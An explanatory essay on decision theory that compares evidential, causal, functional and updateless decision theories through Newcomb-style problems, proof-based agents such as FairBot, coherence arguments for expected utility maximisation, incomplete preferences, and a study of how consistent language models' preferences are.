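The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has already made her prediction and left.

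*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates an action by how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes that action. Your choice is good evidence about the prediction, so

- taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000;
- taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an action only by its effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If it is full with probability p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever p is.

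An EDT agent takes one box and usually leaves with $1 million, while a CDT agent takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, since EDT favours taking one box as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Both agents have done their arithmetic correctly, so a faster computer would not change either one's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, locate the disagreement in one symbol. Each theory tells the agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

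Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and a ↪ o means "if the agent took action a, the outcome would be o". The theories differ only in how they interpret the arrow.

### Where EDT and CDT go wrong

In EDT, the arrow means ordinary conditional probability, so an agent may avoid an action merely because it would be bad news. Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100. In rare cases a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes it nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so it takes the $1. This makes its belief accurate, so experience will not correct it.

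A blackmailer could exploit this habit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. The blackmailer, who is honest and predicts your choices perfectly, finds out whether it does. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying would be proof that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. An agent that pays loses $100,900 on average, because it gets the letter whenever its house has no termites, while an agent that refuses loses $100,000 on average.

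A CDT agent refuses to pay, but does badly when someone can predict it. In one example, Death perfectly predicts where you will be tomorrow and will meet you there. You can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and you value survival at $1,000,000. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give you a 50% chance of survival.

A CDT agent turns the coin down. Suppose it thinks it is 60% likely to flee, and therefore that Death is 60% likely to be in Aleppo. CDT treats Death's location as fixed while the agent considers its options, so staying in Damascus appears to offer a 60% chance of survival. Whatever the agent expects to do, one city will look at least as safe as the coin. The agent knows it will die in either city, but it doesn't use that knowledge when it compares them.

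### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* (FDT) as a replacement. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but we can't consistently imagine the sum having a different answer on only one of them. Similarly, an accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. An FDT agent that imagines taking both boxes also imagines the predictor's model producing that choice, and therefore box B being empty. It calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so it takes one box.

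We can write the three theories as different quantities to maximise:

- EDT: E(U | action = a)
- CDT: E(U | do(action = a))
- FDT: E(U | do(output of my decision function = a))

E is the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting a variable while ignoring whatever normally determines it, then recalculating only what depends on it. CDT sets the agent's physical action, while FDT sets the output of a function, which can also affect other things that compute or model the same function.

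FDT does not treat every correlation this way. In the *smoking lesion* problem, an imaginary lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's decisions. To support the distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine letting a CDT agent make binding promises in advance. Before the predictor examined it, the agent would promise to take one box, but it would see no benefit in promising not to smoke. They still recommend dropping the smoking lesion as an example, because it makes sense only if the agents don't know their own desires.

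FDT also does better than both older theories in some problems. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, you are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether you will. Once you are safe, paying has no benefit, so CDT and EDT agents would keep the money. She therefore usually leaves them to die. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent that would not pay loses $990,000 on average. An FDT agent would pay, and loses $10,990 on average.

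In another case, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent refuses, so she never blackmails it if her predictions are perfect. The FDT agent would pay only if she wrongly started the program against more than 0.1% of agents that refuse, because refusing would then cost more than $1,000 on average.

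| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both | Take one box |
| Termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

### Choosing a policy before looking

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, is a close relative of FDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes it as a combination of two ideas. The agent chooses the output of an algorithm, as in FDT, and it chooses a whole policy, covering everything it might observe, before it takes account of what it has observed. It then looks up what the policy prescribes for its actual situation.

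In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid her $100 after tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100. A CDT or EDT agent that has seen the coin refuses, because it would get nothing in return. A UDT agent pays, because it follows the policy that had the higher expected value before the toss. Paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing.

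An agent that chooses policies can always choose the policy of acting on its observations in the usual way. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that choosing policies can only help, if we measure success by the average over everything that might have happened. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies.

### Would a more intelligent agent correct its own theory?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that if CDT is a mistake, even a very intelligent CDT agent that could change its own program would correct the mistake only partly.

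Suppose a CDT agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can make both players cooperate by rewriting its program, and it does so because 2 is better than 1. If it misses this chance, it will see no reason to rewrite itself after the copying, because changing its program would no longer affect the other player's. CDT therefore recommends different choices before and after the copying, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

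So a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will adopt a rule for cooperating with copies and predictors that examine it from now on. It will not extend the rule to anyone who already has a record of its earlier program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has the agent's original source code and a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. The agent can make itself unable to pay before he decides.

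A UDT agent would change its program so that it couldn't pay, because the researcher's model of it would do the same and he would then not release the virus. A CDT agent reasons that changing its program now can't affect what he concludes from the old code. If he is going to release the virus anyway, being unable to pay will cost the agent an extra $50 million. If it were sure he would release the virus, it would pay almost $50 million to avoid the change.

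Greater intelligence therefore need not lead agents to the same decision theory, even if they can redesign themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares regard CDT's advice to stop using CDT as evidence against it. Some causal decision theorists accept the advice but don't think it counts against CDT. A rational person might be glad to take a pill that made her irrational if someone were about to reward irrational people.

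### Does FDT really do better?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone whose secret would ruin him if it became public, and who can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail the victim again. Under FDT, he should refuse and accept ruin, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

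William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. It reasons that agents who take the left box almost always find it empty and save $100.

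Yudkowsky and Soares defend a milder version of this choice. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in box B if she expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other box when you see that both are full. FDT tells you to leave the $1,000 even though you can see the million. They point out that this has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Many people who think it rational to pay the driver also think it rational to take both transparent boxes, which suggests that our intuitions depend on how the problem is described. I think this weakens the appeal to intuition on both sides, including the intuition that we should pay the driver.

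FDT's defenders rely mainly on the claim that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we compare. Of two people who both face a blackmailer's demand for $1, the one who follows CDT pays and does far better than the one who follows FDT and refuses. FDT looks better only if we also count how often each kind of person gets blackmailed. An engineer designing an agent for a long career would naturally use this second comparison, but that doesn't show that the agent is rational to refuse once it faces the demand. Schwarz also notes that the engineer could instead build a CDT agent that cares about others or is too proud to give in to blackmail. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin and refuse to pay without any new decision theory.

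FDT can also tie an agent's choice to other people's. In Schwarz's example, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same decision and probably followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, while a CDT agent in your position remains childless and has a better life. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a defence of the theory, accepts that having children is the winning choice. That is right only if we count everyone who might have existed, rather than just the people actually making the decision.

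### Which problems are fair?

No decision theory can do best on every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which chooses whichever action comes first alphabetically. It usually does badly, but it would do very well if a predictor gave a million dollars to everyone who used it and fined everyone else. Someone could likewise reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. The same difficulty applies to AIXI, because for any agent one can design an environment that gives it no reward whatever it does.

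Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the comparison to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box. A problem in which someone scans people's brains and punishes them for following CDT is unfair. They have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and they hope that some theory will match or beat all others in every fair problem.

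Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on what each player does, but the FDT agent always matches its copy and is punished, while a CDT agent might act differently and avoid punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself. They don't know of a general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

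It is also unclear where one decision problem ends and another begins. When the boxes are transparent, a person who sees an empty box is poorer because of what she would have done if she had seen a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this fair because they count both cases as the same problem, but they consider it unfair to reward someone for what she would do in a different problem. A defender of CDT could draw the line more narrowly and include only the choice the agent actually faces. CDT would then win, since taking both transparent boxes always gives $1,000 more than taking one.

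Every definition of fairness therefore favours some theories, much as every reference machine favours some agents. FDT's supporters need to justify their definition without assuming that an agent should choose as if its choice also determined its predictors' predictions.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

The definitions of FDT and UDT also have a gap. If a deterministic decision function outputs "one box", its output is as necessary as the fact that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate "two boxes", the agent has to suppose that the function gives an output it cannot give, and work out what else would be different. Claims about what would follow from such an impossible supposition are called *logical counterfactuals*. If the decision function gave a different answer, the predictor's model presumably would too, but it is hard to say in general what else would change.

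In their formal definition of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is given a diagram of what depends on its decision function. They say that working out such diagrams from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

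This comparison helps only while the answer is unknown. As with logical induction, problems arise when an agent has nearly worked out its own decision but still has to evaluate the alternatives.

Schwarz points out that mathematicians do suppose things they know to be false when they prove something by contradiction. They then accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent that reasoned this way could conclude that if it took two boxes, box B would be empty, that box B would be full, and that box B would contain a round square. The agent needs some way to block such conclusions, but then its probabilities may no longer obey the ordinary laws. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is *the kind of agent* who takes two boxes, which is not mathematically impossible, since such agents could exist.

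Defenders of FDT sometimes reply that CDT also needs impossible suppositions. If the laws of physics and the state of the world last year determine that you will take one box, you cannot take two with both held fixed. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical forum post, answers that CDT holds fixed only which things causally depend on the action, not the initial conditions, so the agent never has to imagine that they determine one action while it takes another. Even if this answer fails, imagining a different action seems easier than imagining different mathematics.

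#### Which function is an agent computing?

To apply FDT, we also have to know which other things in the world compute the agent's function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language or deliberately disguised.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator computes the negative of each answer. If they use it to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours in different notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. So if FDT's advice depends on whether two systems compute the same function, it could depend on how people interpret symbols.

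A defender could reply that the agent only needs to know how one output depends on the other. If our calculator shows 7336, we can infer that the other will show −7336, whichever description we prefer. Soares and Fallenstein already consider opponents whose programs are related but not identical to the agent's, such as one that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

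This reply avoids the problem of notation, but it leaves FDT without a clear boundary between predictors and lesions. MacAskill observes that a predictor might do well just by knowing that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. She would not be modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT should treat her like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. Other predictors could model your reasoning in more detail, up to one who simulates your brain. FDT has to change its recommendation somewhere in that range, but it doesn't specify where.

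### The five-and-ten problem

One way to make logical counterfactuals precise is to replace them with proofs. An agent that knows its own program and its surroundings could try to prove statements of the form "if I do this, I will get that", and choose the action with the best proven result. This can go wrong because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

*Löb's theorem* says that a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. This is surprising because the system is supposed to prove only truths, so we might expect it to prove that implication for every sentence. If φ is "1 = 2", the implication amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove 1 = 2. As Levine notes, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

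*Embedded Agency* applies the theorem to an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent searches for a proof of a pair of statements, "if I take the five, I get x dollars" and "if I take the ten, I get y dollars". When it finds such a pair, it takes the note with the larger number. Suppose it searches in an order that would lead it to a proof of the following pair, if there is one, before any other:

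- If I take the five, I get $5.
- If I take the ten, I get $0.

If the agent found a proof of this pair, it would take the five, making the first statement true. The second would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the pair is provable, it is true. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the pair is therefore provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

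The agent's logic is valid and everything it proved is true, but it mistakenly treated "if I take the ten, I get $0" as a description of what the ten is worth.

Changing the order of the search fixes this example. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that starts with the best possible outcome and looks for a proof that some action leads to it. Here the best outcome is $10, and the algorithm can easily prove that taking the ten leads to it. It can't prove that taking the five leads to $10, because if it did, it would take the five and get only $5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false.

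The repair depends on the agent reasoning about itself. If we use the same procedure to find the best option for a different program that always outputs "low", it can prove that this program never outputs "medium". From this it can prove that outputting "medium" would lead to the best possible result, even if "high" is actually better. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose differently, and whether a rock with the word "low" written on it would count as an agent.

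### Cooperating by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs will play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code. A program called *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, neither copy seems able to cooperate until the other does.

Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the two programs' code, so it proves that if φ is provable, φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will do the same. It can also cooperate with programs whose code differs from its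 own, unlike a simpler program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

FairBot's success doesn't settle the dispute between decision theories. A CDT agent that had to submit a program for this game could also choose FairBot, because the program it submits affects what the opponent does. The argument for FDT needs cases where the agent's choice has no such effect.

#### How much depends on the formal system?

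FairBot may search forever, so researchers also study a version called *DupocBot* ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs of up to k symbols. Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when programs of this kind meet, and checked their proofs by computer.

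They settled a question that Andrew Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022. *CupodBot*, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When the two meet, their definitions allow three outcomes. If DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, both cooperate. If CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

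Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so either both find a proof or neither does. They can't both find one, because DupocBot's proof would mean that CupodBot cooperates, while CupodBot's proof would make it defect. So neither finds a proof, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

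This argument depends on the details of the proof system. Critch and colleagues allowed any extension of Peano arithmetic that met certain efficiency requirements. Duclaux and colleagues used one specific system, and wrote one axiom in both orders so that swapping the actions would not change the length of any proof. In a system where proofs about cooperation were slightly shorter than proofs about defection, their argument would not rule out the other two outcomes.

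Some results depend on proof length even in the paper's own system. A program called CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise, so it always cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove this in k symbols or fewer, which means proving that CupodTrollBot's search of up to k symbols fails. Whether such a short proof exists is tied to an open problem about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions. Nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates, even though its action is fully determined.

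The programs also don't lead to a single solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Among eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found some equilibria with full cooperation, one with partial cooperation, and others in which everyone defects. They also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. Under one assumption about the unsettled cases, every sampled population ended in full cooperation, and under the opposite assumption, about 96% did. This suggests that cooperation is easy to reach for these programs, but not that reasoning alone requires it.

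They also proved that reading an opponent's code matters only if it reveals how the opponent will act. If each player could switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes would be those of the original game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players would defect.

### Wei Dai's doubts

Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In a 2023 post, *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever*, he suggested that MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thinks this line of research mainly revealed new problems in a subject that had seemed to have one big problem.

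Some of the problems he raises are familiar, such as how to define logical counterfactuals. He adds that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so it isn't clear how they should judge whether their decisions are linked to anyone else's.

Another problem is that UDT agents can do worse than CDT agents in a mixed population. Suppose nine-tenths of a population follow UDT and the rest follow CDT, and pairs of strangers play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Nobody can tell who follows which theory. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each gets an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If they all defected, each would get only 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and get an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. It is hard to dismiss the game as unfair, because the payoffs depend only on what the players do.

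UDT also has difficulty with selfishness. Before being copied, a selfish agent might want its future copies to share everything equally. Afterwards, each copy would prefer to keep things for itself. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that an agent's preferences are about the world as a whole and don't change with its position in it. Many people's preferences are not like that, and Dai doesn't know what an ideal theory should tell them to do.

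He also worries about races to commit first. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person can't simulate the agent but knows that it can predict her perfectly. She writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. It does, so the better predictor gets the smaller share. Each player would therefore like to commit to a high number without considering what the other will do, but if both write 9, neither gets anything.

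## Do agents become more like the ideal as they become more capable?

CDT, EDT, FDT and AIXI all involve maximising expected utility but differ on what counts as the consequence of a choice. Maximising expected utility is part of the limit of intelligence only if agents get closer to doing it as they become more capable. Chess players do not get closer to making every move in under a second as they improve, so a player who always moves that fast is not the limit of chess skill, even if we can describe such a player precisely. The main argument that more capable agents come closer to maximising expected utility starts from what an agent can lose by having inconsistent preferences.

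### Four axioms and a money pump

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
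- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it would get the same thing otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

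An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of U, and is indifferent if the values are equal.

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. We can set the utility of tea at 1 and water at 0, then look for a gamble between tea and water that the agent finds as good as coffee. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of tea, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The agent should then prefer coffee to a coin toss between tea and water, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

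The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms. One reason is that an agent that breaks them may accept each trade in a series that leaves it worse off overall, which is called a *money pump*. Money pumps exploit inconsistent preferences much as Dutch books exploit inconsistent beliefs.

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with A, pays $1 to trade A for B, another to trade B for C, and a third to trade C for A. It now has A again and $3 less, and the trader can start over.

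An agent that breaks independence can lose money too. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a coin toss for a banana to a coin toss for an apple. It starts with a ticket that gives it an apple if the coin lands heads, and pays $1 to exchange it for one that gives it a banana on heads. If the coin lands heads, it pays another $1 to swap the banana for an apple. It ends up with what the first ticket would have given it, minus $2 on heads or $1 on tails. An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first trade, so such arguments have to make assumptions about how agents plan.

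### The coherence argument

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used such losses to argue that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea. According to this *coherence argument*, any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led into a sure loss, and a sufficiently capable agent would notice and correct the flaw that made this possible. So such agents will maximise expected utility, or at least appear to us to do so, because an agent much more capable than us could have found and removed any inconsistency we could predict in its behaviour.

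Even if the argument works, it leads to a large class of agents rather than a single limit, because two expected utility maximisers can have opposite goals, different priors and different decision theories.

The process might also be slow. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an article from the research group AI Impacts, describes a "coherence pressure" on agents but says it could be too weak to matter. An agent that loses a cent a year through inconsistent preferences has little reason to spend time looking for the cause.

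### Does every agent already maximise something?

Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion is empty, because every policy maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes given the history, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets the highest possible utility at every step.

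A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does the agent that paid $3 to get back to A. If that agent gets its utility from trading in circles, as someone who enjoys trading might, it has given up nothing it values more than the trading.

We can therefore conclude little from the axioms until we decide what counts as an outcome. Trading in a circle is a mistake if an outcome is a snapshot of the world, such as which item the agent holds and how much money it has, but it need not be if an outcome is a whole history. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would concern only snapshots. People's preferences often don't: someone who wants to win an election without cheating, for example, cares how she wins as well as whether she wins.

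If we allow every utility function, every agent already maximises expected utility, so agents can't become more like expected utility maximisers. The coherence argument must therefore be about *which* utility functions capable agents will have. Shah thinks intelligence alone doesn't determine this, because an agent could understand the world perfectly and never use that understanding to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build agents rather than about intelligence.

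Some defenders reply that the argument was always about agents with goals, and that expected utility is the right way to model an agent that cares about future outcomes. Limiting the argument to such agents makes it more plausible, but leaves open whether capable agents will have goals.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that a system will probably seem to have goals if it is useful to model it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot's utility function is a list of its movements, so we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down. By contrast, knowing that a strong chess program tries to win lets us predict that it will beat us, even if we can't predict its moves. We could try to measure how useful such a model is by comparing the length of the utility function with the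 length of the policy, but both lengths would depend on the reference machine.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She argues that the coherence arguments imply a pressure on advanced AI to become goal-directed, which she defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

A later defence is that training tends to make agents more consistent. If developers reward an AI system for its results, strategies that waste resources by going in circles will get less reward, and training will tend to remove them. Evolution may have done the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. Developers already reward language models for correct answers and working programs, which is a good reason to expect these models to move somewhat towards the ideal. But training removes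 only the inconsistencies that reduce reward, so how far an agent moves depends on the tasks it trains on.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It shows that every Pareto optimal policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances the agent might face, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

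Critics thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. For example, one can prove that an agent's preferences are transitive if nobody can money-pump it and it can always name a price for swapping one thing for another. However, an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences, so this theorem doesn't answer Thornley's objection to completeness.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose it has no preference between a piano and a trip to Peru. If it is indifferent, adding $10 to the piano will make it choose the piano. If it still has no preference after the $10 is added, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

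Let A be the piano, A+ the piano with $10, and B the trip. The agent prefers A+ to A, and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+ and has no objection to trading it for B, and then B for A. If it makes both trades, it will have A when it could have kept A+.

The agent can avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up. Thornley suggests that it should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has traded A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

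Sami Petersen has developed this approach into a formal rule about whole plans. Roughly, the agent considers every plan available at the start and rules out any plan whose result is worse than another's. Here the possible results are A+, B and A, so the agent rules out the plan that ends with A and may follow either of the others.

Comparing plans also prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent starts with A, and someone will give it A+ only in exchange for B. If it traded only when it definitely preferred what it would receive, it would refuse to swap A for B and miss the chance to get A+. Petersen's rule excludes keeping A, because the agent could get A+ by swapping A for B and then B for A+.

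The rule assumes that the agent knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley argues that if an agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, we can blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

One reply is that an agent that plans far enough ahead will act more and more as if it had no gaps. Let B+ be the trip with $10, and suppose the agent has a gap between either version of the piano and either version of the trip. If a coin lands heads, the agent has A and can trade it for B+. If the coin lands tails, the agent has B and can trade it for A+.

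| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Never trade | A | B |
| Trade only after heads | B+ | B |
| Trade only after tails | A | A+ |
| Always trade | B+ | A+ |

If the agent considers each offer separately, it is free to keep what it has. But always trading gives an even chance of A+ or B+, which is better than the even chance of A or B it gets by never trading. Petersen's rule therefore excludes never trading. Each of the other three plans is best for some expected utility maximiser: one that loves travel, one that loves music, or one that values the piano and the trip about equally.

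An agent that used the rule to plan for every situation it might face would be hard to tell apart from an expected utility maximiser. But real agents can't plan that far ahead, so an agent could become much more capable and still keep many of its gaps.

Designers might also want AI systems to depart from the ideal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a safe AI assistant has to allow for incomplete preferences because people have them. Someone who can't compare two options may choose differently between them on different days, and an assistant that assumes complete preferences will treat her as irrational. They would also give up continuity, so that obeying an order to shut down takes absolute priority over success at any task. If developers follow this advice, even very capable agents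 could violate two of the four axioms by design.

### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models come closer to maximising expected utility as they become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would count as having no preference.

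They then measured how often a model's choices among three outcomes formed a cycle. A model choosing at random would form one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. The rate fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to find a utility function that fits each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they represented the utility of each outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

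Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit them.

Larger models also valued gambles more as an expected utility maximiser would. The utility they assigned to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election.

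The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would always name it.

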